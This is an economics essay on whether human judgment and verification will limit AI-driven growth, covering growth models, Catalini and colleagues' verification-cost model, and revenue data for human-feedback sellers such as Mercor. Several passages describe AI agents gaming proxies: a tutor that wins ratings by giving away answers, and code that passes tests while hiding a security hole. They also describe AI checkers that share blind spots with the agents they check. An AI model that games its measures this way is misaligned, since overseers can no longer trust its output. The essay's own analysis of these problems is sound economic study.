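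The right-hand columns of the table show how much this matters. If machines did all cognitive work but people still did their present share of physical work, output would rise by about a fifth with σ at 0.3. If people supplied only judgment, and it made up the same illustrative 5% of costs as before, output could rise to 3.6 times its present level with the same σ. With σ at 0.5, output would rise to 1.5 times its present level in the first case and could rise to 20 times in the second. The model therefore gives at most an upper bound on how much judgment alone would hold back growth.

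That bound has two weak points. The model uses one σ for every pair of tasks, and if judgment is harder to replace than the average task, it could hold the economy back more than its share of costs suggests. The bound also applies only to the level of output and the time it takes to get there, not to the long-run growth rate. In the very long run, growth falls to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they still have to do, whether those are 3% of all tasks or 30%. If the share is smaller, the economy is much richer by the time it slows down.

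### The critics

Two critics have argued that Jones and Tonetti expect too little from AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks their historical accounting is reasonable but objects to projecting it forward with a model that contains nothing specific to AI. He was responding to the January draft, but most of his points apply equally to the later one.

He objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Real companies would aim their research at bottlenecks, because they could profit most there. If human checking became the most expensive step in producing a contract, companies would focus on improving it. He also notes that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI systems that specifically improve AI research. AI might also change how research works, by helping scientists combine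 earlier results or choose better experiments, in which case data from past decades would be a poor guide.

Coey also proposes adding a separate stock of digital workers, which companies could expand much faster than the human workforce. This would relieve a bottleneck only if digital workers could do the bottleneck task, so the proposal partly assumes the answer. His last suggestion, to let better machines make people better at human tasks, bears more directly on judgment. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so this never happens. But software that highlights every unusual clause in a contract clearly helps the lawyer who checks it. If such tools keep improving, output per hour of judgment could rise much faster than 0.5% a year, even though every contract still needs a lawyer. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building the models, and he has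 not shown how much faster growth would be with his changes.

The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts more of the model but disputes its numerical inputs. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a draft that seems to be later than March. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned from one task to others, and that this has barely affected data that end between 2017 and 2023. He expects that around the end of this decade robots will do general labour as well as a typical person, and says this forecast explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones about growth. After that, he expects the weak links to be things like energy. Humans might still care for dementia patients, but he doubts that an expanding economy needs that care.

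σ still matters once the weak links are no longer human labour, although he says otherwise. If energy is scarce, for example, σ determines how much the shortage reduces output. His better point is that an energy shortage need not last, because machines can build power stations, whereas they cannot build lawyers.

History is the best answer to both critics. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Companies had strong reasons to remove bottlenecks throughout that time, yet growth did not speed up. Self-driving cars, which Jones uses as an example in his slides, are a good test of Coey's argument about incentives. The reward for automating driving was obvious and enormous, but the change is still under way more than twenty years after driverless cars completed a desert race run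 by the Pentagon's research agency in 2005. Jones also recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

This answer works well against the view that explosive growth will start as soon as AI performs most tasks. It is weaker against the claim that AI will learn the remaining tasks together. Electric motors and self-driving software each did one kind of thing, and people had to reinvent the work around them. A system that can learn most jobs would not need a separate twenty-year effort for each. Jones and Tonetti estimate how hard the remaining tasks are to automate by fitting a curve to the order in which narrow machines took over earlier ones, and they say this curve cannot settle how automation ends.

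A task model with weak links can also give much faster growth when AI spreads quickly. In the most extreme scenario in a paper by Korinek and colleagues, published by Anthropic's research institute, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. They attach no probabilities to either. The extreme scenario leaves GDP 32% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. A gain of that size can produce very fast growth for a few years even if the tasks that still require people continue to limit output.

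### Where explosive growth comes from

A different line of work examines how growth could explode if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti's examples include Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review of the arguments for explosive growth and *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI that links advances in computing, algorithms and automation to the wider economy and lets users change the assumptions online.

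The mechanism is simple enough to follow with their own figures. Suppose a country invests 20% of its output in new machines, and 5% of its machines wear out each year. Then

growth of the machine stock = 20% × (output / machines) − 5%.

As long as essential tasks need people, adding machines eventually leads to a shortage of workers, and output per machine falls. If machines can do every task, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and output per machine depends only on how good the machines are. A stock of machines worth $100 that produces $40 of output a year grows by 3% a year. If better machines raise that output to $80, the stock grows by 11% a year, and at $160 it grows by 27%. If faster growth also pays for more research, which improves the machines again, nothing in the equations stops growth from continuing to accelerate.

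Jones and Tonetti agree with all of this. In their own simulations, growth explodes when machines take over every task, even with σ at 0.3. The camps therefore differ in their assumptions about how soon, if ever, machines will do the last essential human tasks. Restrepo's result that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work depends on assuming that machines will become able to do these tasks. A step that the law reserves for people would break that assumption, but only if the step is essential to production as a whole. For example, contracts that need a human signature would not hold back growth for long if companies could do without such contracts.

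### Bottlenecks inside research

Weak links can also slow the production of ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research and development, according to Charles Jones and Tonetti. They say he uses the cost shares of research tasks, much as they use cost shares for the economy as a whole.

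Under their formula, if machines did half of all research, measured by cost, for free and without limit, effective research would rise by only about 35% with σ at 0.3, because the other half would limit the total. Knowledge would grow by less than that, since new ideas get harder to find. In Korinek and colleagues' model, 1% more research eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 0.35%, so the stock would end up about 11% larger than otherwise. Growth would be faster for a while and then return to normal.

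The gains from AI in research would also take a long time to arrive. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is on course to become 10% larger than it would be without AI, but by 2030 it is only 0.6% larger. They assume that AI does only cognitive work, so physical tasks such as running experiments hold research back. They also leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and say their estimate is probably a lower bound.

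A limit on research and a limit on production affect growth differently. Suppose machines make all goods but only people can produce ideas. Output then has no ceiling, but growth can't keep accelerating. Even if $100 of machines produces $80 a year and never gets any better, the economy still grows by 11% a year by building more machines. Now suppose machines do all the research, but a person has to inspect every aircraft before it flies. Better wing designs don't raise the number of aircraft that inspectors can pass, but a better scanner does. Automated research could therefore lift this ceiling if some of the new ideas make inspectors faster. Jones and Tonetti's model can't separate the two cases, because it produces ideas from ordinary output and applies the same automation to both.

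In the abstract of the working paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones writes that computers can invert matrices at great speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This may be less true in mathematics, where AI has recently made rapid progress and nobody has to wait for an experiment. In medicine, a good choice of trial can save years, and if AI proposes a thousand plausible trials, somebody still has to choose among them. If those choices are the bottleneck, the people who make them should receive a growing share of research budgets as AI makes the rest of research cheaper.

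## The argument that human checking is the binding constraint

The growth models group judgment with all the other work that machines can't yet do. In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb instead examined the parts of a single decision and argued that judgment becomes more valuable as machines improve. Catalini and colleagues think machines will learn most judgment too, and that the lasting limit is the time people have to check machines' work.

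### Cheap prediction and flexible people

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the example of a visit to the doctor. X-rays and blood tests provide data. Prediction means estimating what would probably happen under treatment A and under treatment B. Judgment means weighing those outcomes for a particular patient, given her age, her family and her attitude to risk. Then somebody gives the treatment, and the patient may or may not recover. If machines lower the price of prediction, doctors will use more of it, and the things they use alongside it, including judgment, will become more valuable.

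*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) treats judgment as the effort of thinking through what each possible situation would be worth. Better prediction raises the value of judgment only if that work is not too difficult, a condition that popular versions of the argument tend to drop. For example, a perfect forecast of how a court would read a clause is no use to a manager who can't work out how much the clause matters to the company.

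Their later model describes how people improve a piece of work in rounds. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a worker spots a way to improve the work with probability γ in each round, makes the improvement, and stops the first time nothing comes to mind. If each improvement is worth M after costs, the whole process is worth

V = γM / (1 − γ).

Suppose an AI tool doubles M from 1 to 2. V rises from 4 to 8 for someone who spots an improvement 80% of the time, and from 9 to 18 for someone who spots one 90% of the time. The second person gains more than twice as much, so the tool complements what the paper calls opportunity judgment, the skill of spotting improvements. It also usually complements payoff judgment, the skill of knowing what to do in a given situation, unless people with the tool reduce their effort so much that results get worse.

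Full automation is at a disadvantage in this model because somebody has to specify the machine's judgment before the work begins. Suppose a machine spots only 90% of the improvements a person would have spotted. The process stops at the first failure, so a person with γ at 90% makes nine improvements on average, while the machine, with γ at 81%, makes about 4.3. Each of the machine's improvements must therefore be worth 2.1 times as much as the person's for the machine to be worth using alone. Giving the person a better tool makes automation less attractive. If the tool doubles the value of each improvement the person makes, each of the machine's must be worth 4.2 times what the person's were worth originally.

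The result depends on the assumption that the tool improves while the automated system does not. If the same technical advance also lets the automated system spot 99% of what a person would, the figure falls back from 4.2 to 2.2, so the two effects almost cancel out. In support of their argument, Agrawal and colleagues cite AT&T, which took nearly a century to automate telephone switching fully, and retail banking, where jobs increased after cash machines were introduced. But unlike telephone exchanges, current AI systems can learn from their operators.

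### Why checking might outlast other judgment

Catalini and colleagues make roughly this objection. They expect AI agents to learn both to spot opportunities and to choose the right action, by trying out huge numbers of combinations and simulating the results. The human advantage in flexibility then shrinks whenever somebody turns another piece of experience into data. But the number of things a person can look at, in their view, doesn't grow. A manager who can judge the work of one agent doesn't have enough hours to judge the work of a hundred running at once.

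This is a better argument for a lasting constraint, because it would hold even if machines were as adaptable as people. But if an agent can learn to choose the right action in a new situation, why can't a second agent learn to tell whether the first chose correctly?

Catalini and colleagues answer that some qualities are hard to measure, and that an agent trained on a measurable substitute will learn to satisfy the substitute. One of their examples is a tutoring system that gets high student satisfaction ratings by giving away the answers. A second tutoring system trained on the same ratings would presumably fail to detect the problem.

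Part of their answer follows from how they define verification. In their model, a check that can be reduced to a measurement, such as a software test, stops counting as verification and becomes ordinary machine work. Verification is then whatever checking machines can't yet do reliably, so by definition people have to do it. The economic question is how much of such checking there is and how quickly the amount shrinks.

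### Two costs and four regions

The model compares two costs for every task in the economy. The first is the cost to automate:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing × knowledge).

When computing doubles, this cost halves for every task at once. The second is the cost to verify:

cost to verify = checker's wage × feedback delay / checker's experience.

Feedback delay is the time until an outcome is known, which may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience shortens the delay, because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it.

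An invented example shows how widely the second cost varies. For simplicity, suppose all checkers earn $150 an hour. Suppose also that an experienced checker cuts the effective delay to a hundredth of its length, while a less experienced one cuts it to a tenth.

| Task | Delay in working hours | Cost to verify, experienced checker | Cost to verify, less experienced checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a compiler error | 1 minute | 2.5 cents | 25 cents |
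| Legal brief, until the court rules | 1,000 | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Venture investment, until the start-up succeeds or fails | 16,000 | $24,000 | $240,000 |

Companies automate a task when the machine costs less than a worker, and they check the result when checking costs less than a set budget. These two thresholds divide all work into four groups. Suppose the budget is $5,000 and machines can already write code and briefs cheaply.

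The compiler fix falls in what Catalini and colleagues call the Safe Industrial Zone, where work is cheap to automate and affordable to check. The brief does too, as long as experienced lawyers are available to check it. If only less experienced checkers are available, it moves to the Runaway Risk Zone, where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Choosing a start-up to invest in begins in the Pure Tacit Zone, where work is too hard to automate and too expensive to check, but it also moves into the Runaway Risk Zone as computing gets cheaper. The last zone, the Human Artisan Zone, contains work that is hard to automate but easy to check, such as mending a dripping tap.

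The map is useful, and the emphasis on feedback delay seems right. But the formula behind it is odd, because it bases the cost of checking a legal brief on the six months before the ruling, not the three hours a lawyer might take to read it. Catalini and colleagues defend this by saying that the checker is responsible for the result until the outcome is known. But the cost of carrying a risk depends on how likely a loss is and how big it would be, and the formula includes neither. The core model also doesn't let the checking budget vary with the stakes, though an investor about to put $10 million into a start-up would probably be willing to spend $24,000 on checking it.

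In an extension of the model, more experienced checkers work faster but cost more per check, because pay rises faster than experience. If pay rises with the 1.5th power of experience, for example, a checker with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, so each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this a verification cost disease. A company facing those prices would hire less experienced checkers unless they missed more faults. The formula has no term for missed faults.

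### Unchecked work as a leak

The share of machine work that falls in the safe region is the verifiable share, s. Only that part counts towards production:

routine work done = human hours on routine tasks + s × machine labour.

The rest adds nothing, and some of it does damage. Catalini and colleagues give each economy an alignment score, τ, between 0 and 1, for how closely its agents follow what people actually want. The harmful part is

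leak = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × machine labour,

and the economy loses it from the resources that people could otherwise have consumed or invested. Their examples include software that passes every test but contains a hidden security hole, and an automated hedge fund whose steady returns conceal the risk of collapse.

If there are 1,000 units of machine labour, s is 20% and τ is 90%, people verify 200 units, which are productive. The leak is 80 of the other 800. The remaining 720 do what people wanted, but in the model they produce nothing because nobody checked them.

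That is a very strong assumption, because a sound contract binds both parties whether or not a lawyer has read it. If the 720 unchecked units counted, useful machine labour would be 920 units instead of 200. Companies might still refuse to rely on unchecked work, since they can't tell the good units from the bad ones. If one in ten unchecked contracts is faulty, relying on all of them is profitable only if a faulty contract loses less than nine times what a sound one earns. The assumption is therefore reasonable for aircraft parts but not for advertising copy. It also leaves out an obvious way around the bottleneck, making agents reliable enough that most of their work needs no check.

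Catalini and colleagues expect companies to run unchecked agents, because the company keeps the savings while other people bear many of the losses. They therefore don't expect a shortage of checkers to limit the quantity of machine work. They propose making companies pay for failures. In their model, a company that has to pay spends more on checking as it runs more agents, while one that doesn't have to pay spends as little as possible. They warn of a "Hollow Economy" with impressive statistics and a lot of defective output. That could make people poorer, but it is a different problem from a lack of checkers stopping production.

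### Is there a cap in the equations?

In their introduction, though, Catalini and colleagues state that economic value remains "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". They also describe verification as the ultimate weak link, so that even if machines did 99% of the work, the last 1% of human oversight would prevent runaway growth. A weak link of that kind requires an elasticity of substitution below 1. Their equations set it at exactly 1:

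effective labour = judgment^(1−α) × routine work^α,

output = knowledge × capital^φ × effective labour^(1−φ).

Judgment here is the hours people spend steering and verifying, multiplied by their experience. Routine work is the sum given earlier, including verified machine labour. The illustrative values are α = 1/2 and φ = 1/3. If verified machine labour is already much larger than the human hours spent on routine tasks, doubling it raises effective labour by 41% and output by 26%, with no extra hours of judgment. Each further doubling raises output by another 26%. Output has no upper limit as long as the verifiable share doesn't fall as fast as machine labour grows.

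The verifiable share might not fall that fast. In the core model, it depends on wages, delays, experience, the budget and the cost of automation, but not on the number of agents or the hours people spend checking. An economy could therefore run a million times as many agents and still verify the same fraction of their work. Cheaper computing increases the share at first, because more of the checkable tasks become worth automating. The paper's later claim that the growing volume of machine work forces the share to zero doesn't follow from these equations. In the model, the share shrinks mainly if checkers lose experience, which Catalini and colleagues fear will happen as automation removes the junior jobs where people learn.

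The claim about a strict cap is defensible if it means only that, at any given moment, people can't benefit from more machine work than the verifiable share allows. That limit rises whenever machine labour grows.

In the model, machine labour grows in proportion to capital, and capital has diminishing returns, so lasting growth also needs new knowledge. With the same illustrative values, 1% growth in knowledge each year gives 3% growth in output. A constant leak works like faster wear and tear on capital. Suppose people invest a fixed fraction of output, and each year 5% of capital wears out and the leak takes another 2%. Output ends up 36% lower than it would be without the leak, but it still grows by 3% a year.

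The equations also conflict with Catalini and colleagues' expectation that large gains will go to people who verify and take responsibility. With an elasticity of 1, judgment's share of total income stays constant, at a third in this example, whereas it should rise if judgment were becoming the binding constraint. People do end up earning nearly all their pay from judgment, but that is because machines take over the income people used to earn from routine work.

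### What a real ceiling would take

One way to get a ceiling is to set the elasticity between judgment and routine work below 1, which would limit effective labour just as it limited output in the earlier formula. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that other elasticities are possible and say they chose 1 to keep the model manageable.

The other way is closer to what the word "bandwidth" suggests. Suppose a hundred lawyers can each check five contracts a day. Together they can verify 500 a day, whether machines draft 1,000 or a million. The verifiable share falls from 50% to 0.05%, exactly offsetting the growth in drafting. If every important kind of work were like this, verified machine labour would stop growing.

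Even then, the ceiling would limit only effective labour. Output could still rise through knowledge and capital, as it did before AI in economies with a fixed workforce. In the example above, annual growth would fall from 3% to 1.5%. Growth would stop altogether only if knowledge and capital also couldn't make up for the missing checks.

For human checking to put a ceiling on growth, the number of checks per hour would also have to stay fixed. Catalini and colleagues recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into a few signals an expert can read quickly. If such tools keep improving, verified work can keep growing with the same hundred lawyers. The case for a ceiling therefore depends on whether output per hour of judgment can keep rising, which their model does not determine.

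### When AI checks AI

A machine that could check other machines would remove most of the constraint. Catalini and colleagues include this possibility in their model, where companies use either a human check or an AI check, whichever is cheaper, and the cost of the AI check falls towards zero as computing grows. They reject AI checking as a solution because an agent and its AI checker may have learned from the same data and share the same blind spots.

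Suppose an AI agent makes a serious mistake in ten of every hundred contracts. An AI checker that catches 80% of them leaves two faulty contracts. If the checker tends to miss the same mistakes as the agent and catches only 20%, it leaves eight. A company that expected two now has four times as many, and it may have dismissed its human checkers because it expected so few. Eight is still better than ten, so the harm comes from the company's false confidence in the AI check, not from the check itself.

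How serious this is depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. The model represents correlation with a penalty, κ, that multiplies the speed at which agents drift away from what people want. Catalini and colleagues assume that κ is much greater than 1 but don't estimate it, so the model shows what would happen if AI checking failed, not that it does fail. Estimating κ would require measuring how AI checkers perform, and it probably differs a great deal between tasks. Using a different model as the checker, or giving the checker outside evidence such as court records, should lower the correlation. Human experts who went to the same law schools also miss some of the same errors.

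A large penalty isn't always enough to produce the result, either. Alignment settles at

τ = oversight / (oversight + κ × drift × gap),

where the gap is the share of tasks that machines can do affordably minus the share that people can afford to verify. With oversight at 0.1, drift at 0.1, a gap of 0.4 and no penalty (κ = 1), alignment settles at 71%. With κ at 10 it falls to 20%. But cheap AI checks also reduce the measured gap. If they close it completely, the penalty multiplies zero, and alignment goes to 100% however large κ is. To get the warning out of the equation, one has to leave the gap at what human checkers could manage and ignore the AI checks. That may well be the right choice when the AI checks are worthless, but then the equation assumes the conclusion.

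### When quality multiplies

Another theory explains why the last human tasks could become very valuable without any runaway effect. The economist Michael Kremer named it in 1993 after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to AI. A job consists of several tasks, and the value of the result is the product of their qualities, so one badly done task spoils the rest. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

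*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, sets out the algebra, which can be applied to a lawyer's work on a contract. Suppose she divides her day equally between research, drafting, comparing versions and checking, and achieves a quality of 1 on each. The result is the product of the four, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If machines do the first three tasks, also at a quality of 1, she can spend four times as long checking, which raises the quality of her checking to 4 and the result to 4. Even if the machines achieved a quality of only 0.63 on each of their tasks, more than a third worse than hers, the result would be no worse than before.

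If machines keep improving, the value of her check first rises and then disappears. With machine quality at θ, the result is 4θ³ if she checks and θ⁴ if a machine does that too. Leaving aside wages and the cost of the machines, these are the amounts she adds:

| Machine quality, θ | Result with her check | Result without her | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
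| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 172 | 150 | 21 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

A human checker can be most valuable shortly before a machine replaces her. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that companies may have to automate several tasks together because automating one changes the return to automating the others. Both results mean that current pay for checking is a poor guide to future pay.

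In this theory, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so the quality of the result has no ceiling either. While she checks, that quality is 4θ³, which keeps growing as machines improve even though her own quality never rises above 4. It would stop growing only if the worst task alone determined it.

In Gans and Goldfarb's theory, automation gives the lawyer more time per contract, whereas in Catalini and colleagues' theory, machines produce so many contracts that she has less. Either can happen, depending on demand. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can put more care into strategy, but adds that lower costs may bring in more customers. If clients want about as many contracts as before, the lawyer can spend the extra time improving each one, but if lower prices make them want fifty times as many, contracts will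 arrive faster than she can check them.

When work queues up for human checking, companies also have a reason to automate the checking. Aleximas compares two companies that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. At the first, the worker has nineteen other tasks and stays on the payroll, while at the second it is the worker's last task, so automating it saves the entire wage. Checking therefore becomes the most attractive task to automate once it is all that people still do. That makes it less likely to remain a bottleneck merely because it was the last task left, though a company still needs a machine that can do the checking.

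Companies may hand checking to machines before machines do it better than people. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of necessary steps. They find that a company can do best by giving AI a step that people do better, if AI already does the steps around it and all of them can run as one chain. Existing patterns of automation fit the model, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. The same reasoning could apply to checks in the middle of a process. If a contract passes through five automated steps and a lawyer reads it only at the end, it gets one human check where it might have had five. The lawyer's output per hour of judgment rises even though she is no better at checking.

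## Whether demand for human feedback is rising

Companies rarely publish what they pay for judgment. Human feedback is a partial exception, because AI developers buy much of it from outside sellers who often announce their sales. These sales cover only grading outputs and writing rubrics, reference answers and tests, so we can infer little from them about the cost of having a contract checked or signed.

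The sellers measure their business in ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose an AI developer pays a seller $150 for an hour of a lawyer's grading, and the lawyer gets $100. The seller's gross revenue is $150, but it keeps $50 after paying the lawyer. If its gross revenue was $100 million last month, it may advertise an annualised run rate of $1.2 billion, although it has never earned that much in a year. A run rate overstates what a fast-growing company earned over the past year, and one large project can inflate it.

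### What the sellers have earned

The best figures are for Mercor. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, based on the company's financial documents. About two-thirds of that went to contractors, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese digest of the article, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The last column of the table below is estimated from Mercor's reported gross margins.

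| Date | Seller | Measure | Gross | Left after paying contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Mercor | Run rate | $35 million | unknown |
| March 2025 | Mercor | Run rate | $100 million | $27 million |
| 2025, a few months after launch | Handshake | Run rate | $5–10 million | unknown |
| September 2025 | Mercor | Run rate | over $450 million | $120 million |
| Whole of 2025 | Mercor | Revenue | $361 million | $97 million |
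| End of 2025 | Mercor | Run rate | $760 million | $205 million |
| January 2026 | Handshake | Run rate | $550 million | unknown |
| Later in 2026 | Handshake | Run rate | nearly $1 billion | unknown |
| First half of 2026 | Mercor | Revenue | $614 million | $200 million |
| June 2026 | Mercor | Run rate | $2 billion | $660 million |
| October 2026 | Mercor | Run rate | $3 billion | $0.9–1.2 billion |

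These numbers are not equally reliable. The run rates for March and September 2025 come from the news site TechCrunch, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2025). The $2 billion comes from Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, who said the rate had doubled in four months, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. The figures for the end of 2024, the end of 2025 and October 2026 are estimates in *Mercor*, a profile by Sacra, which sells research to investors. They fit the documents fairly well. A smooth rise in the run rate from $760 million to $2 billion would have brought in about $640 million over six months, and Mercor took in $614 million.

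Mercor's revenue grew roughly tenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The Information reported that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, which puts revenue for the whole of 2025 at $361 million. A smooth path through the published run rates gives about $60 million for the first half of 2025. 茄子 mistakenly reports the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier. That would have required an average run rate of $722 million in the first half of 2025, and Mercor had only just passed $450 million that September.

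Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and started selling training data in 2025. Two people familiar with its finances gave its figures to The Information. Scale AI, Surge AI, Micro1 and Snorkel AI also compete for this work. All four are private and publish no accounts, so any total for the market is partly a guess. According to Zeff's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, Foody has said that Surge and Scale also report their revenue gross, so their headline figures probably include contractors' pay too.

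Mercor's growth overstates the growth of the market. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, and some of Scale's customers reportedly stopped working with it. Mercor's run rate more than quadrupled between March and September 2025, apparently in part because it picked up the business Scale had lost. The growth in 2026 is hard to explain this way, because Mercor and Handshake together added well over $1 billion to their run rates in about six months. Total demand would have stayed flat only if their rivals had lost a similar amount.

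### More hours, but not better pay

Spending on human feedback can rise because developers buy more hours, pay more for the same work, or switch to more expensive people. Of these, only higher pay for the same work would be good evidence of scarcity.

Mercor's contractors received about $410 million in the first half of 2026. Sacra reports average pay of more than $85 an hour, so they worked at most 4.8 million hours. That is equivalent to about 4,600 full-time workers, or around six hours a week for each of the 30,000 or so contractors active in a typical week. Even at October's run rate of $3 billion, Mercor would need fewer than 12,000 full-time workers. This is a small workforce for the most prominent seller in a market that supposedly faces a shortage of experts.

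Most of the growth must have come from more hours worked. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, Mercor's gross run rate rose 2.6-fold while the contractors' share fell from about 73% to 67%, so their total pay rose about 2.4-fold. If higher hourly pay had accounted for all of that, the average would have risen from $85 to more than $200, and nothing in the published rates suggests such a jump. Average hourly pay may still have risen somewhat as lawyers and doctors replaced generalists, but Mercor publishes no series that separates changes in pay from changes in hours.

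Pay for comparable work seems to have fallen. In November 2025 Mercor ended a large project for Meta, code-named Musen, and then offered the contractors similar work at lower pay. Business Insider, which saw emails about the change, reported that thousands of people lost work, and that cuts and falling rates were widespread in the industry. Wilkins, at the news site Futurism, also describes AI companies cancelling thousands of contracts and restarting the work at much lower rates.

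The journalist Josh Dzieza found the same pattern when he interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Almost Social, 2026) quotes from the feature, and *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) is a Chinese version of it. Nearly everyone he spoke to at Mercor said that, as a project went on, the requirements grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. A former journalist he calls Katya had a third project that was nearly identical to her first, but the tasks were harder and it paid $8 an hour less. A retail expert's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Even at a constant hourly rate, the buyer was paying her less than half as much for each finished task.

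Some workers also turned off the time-tracking software, read the instructions unpaid, or finished a task off the clock so that managers wouldn't remove them for being slow. Real hours are therefore higher than recorded, and real hourly pay is lower. But recorded hours can also overstate how much human judgment buyers get. The retail expert, short of time, asked two chatbots how to make her task harder for a chatbot, so her buyer paid for human judgment and got some machine output with it. The data companies forbid this and try to catch it.

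The first section suggested that if the supply of judgment grows slowly, the hourly rate should rise when employers want several times as many hours. Demand for human feedback has multiplied, but pay for a given piece of work has fallen, so on the evidence so far its supply does not grow slowly. I would not expect this to hold at every scale, though, because the firms that sell feedback have been hiring in an unusually weak market for graduates and professionals. In August 2025, job postings on Handshake were more than 16% lower than a year earlier, and applications per job were 26% higher. A screenwriter whose show now has ChatGPT draft its episodes may accept terms he would have refused in 2022. If hiring recovers, the same hours could become more expensive.

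### From rating answers to building practice offices

The work has changed a great deal since Ouyang and colleagues paid about 40 contractors to rank answers. For the first versions of ChatGPT, thousands of people at companies such as Scale and Surge wrote example replies and rated the best ones. According to Dzieza's feature, developers later began to worry that this training produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception because software tests can score the results. For work such as financial analysis and advertising, developers have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write the scoring criteria.

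This has created a long chain of jobs. One person writes a rubric for a task, and another grades the rubric. Someone uses the rubric to score a chatbot's answers, and someone else writes the ideal answer or explains step by step how to reach it. Developers often want rubrics only for tasks that their models still get wrong, so workers must first come up with a request that the model handles badly. These failures can be hard to predict. A model may solve advanced physics problems, for example, but tell a traveller to change between two railway lines that don't connect.

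The most elaborate jobs simulate a whole workplace. Mercor gives a team of consultants, bankers or lawyers its own email accounts, calendars and chat, and asks them to play the staff of an invented company. One team, sometimes working 16 hours a day, produced the files of a mining business that was deciding whether to build data centres. A second team then used the presentations, minutes and forecasts to set tasks within that company that a model would fail. One team's name included "World No. 133", so there are probably many of these simulated workplaces.

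Finding failures becomes harder as models improve. A lawyer who once needed ten minutes to find a task that a model failed may now need an afternoon, so the developer buys more hours for each useful example. This is the best reason to think better models increase the demand for experts. But models can also help search for their own weaknesses, as the retail expert discovered, and a simulated office can produce many tasks once people have built it. Output per hour of judgment might rise or fall, and we can't tell which from Mercor's figures.

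The contracts for this work are short. Katya's first project stopped after she had worked on it for two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Workers on another project waited for messages about new tasks and stopped what they were doing when one arrived, because the available work could run out quickly. This stop-and-start demand would be expected if developers need human feedback for each new model rather than each time a model is used.

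In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds software environments where AI agents can practise. Foody had already invested in Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), and he later wrote that its team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Some researchers think that practice in such environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks, according to 茄子, though Mercor maintains that experts remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields like law. The purchase makes sense for Mercor whether demand for human feedback rises or falls, because it gives the company a stake in the technology that might shrink its main business.

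### Human data against compute and revenue

If human judgment were becoming the input that limits growth, spending on it should rise faster than spending on machines. The obvious test for human feedback is to compare what AI developers spend on it with what they spend on the computing power, or compute, to build and run their models.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), allows a rough version of the test. It gives revenue of $16.3 billion and compute costs of nearly $9 billion for the first half of 2026. Compute is the company's largest operating expense, and $5.6 billion of it fell in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). These totals don't separate what Anthropic pays for human data, so human data's share is unknown. The next best option is to compare how fast Mercor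 and Anthropic have grown.

| | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor's revenue, 2025 to first half of 2026 at an annual pace | $361 million | $1.2 billion | 3.4-fold |
| Anthropic's revenue, same periods | $4.6 billion | $32.6 billion | 7.1-fold |
| Mercor's run rate, end of 2025 to October 2026 | $760 million | $3 billion | 3.9-fold |
| Anthropic's run rate, same dates | $9 billion | $80 billion | 8.9-fold |
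| Mercor's revenue, first to second quarter of 2026 | about $230 million | about $380 million | 1.6 to 1.8-fold |
| Anthropic's compute costs, same quarters | about $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | 1.7-fold |

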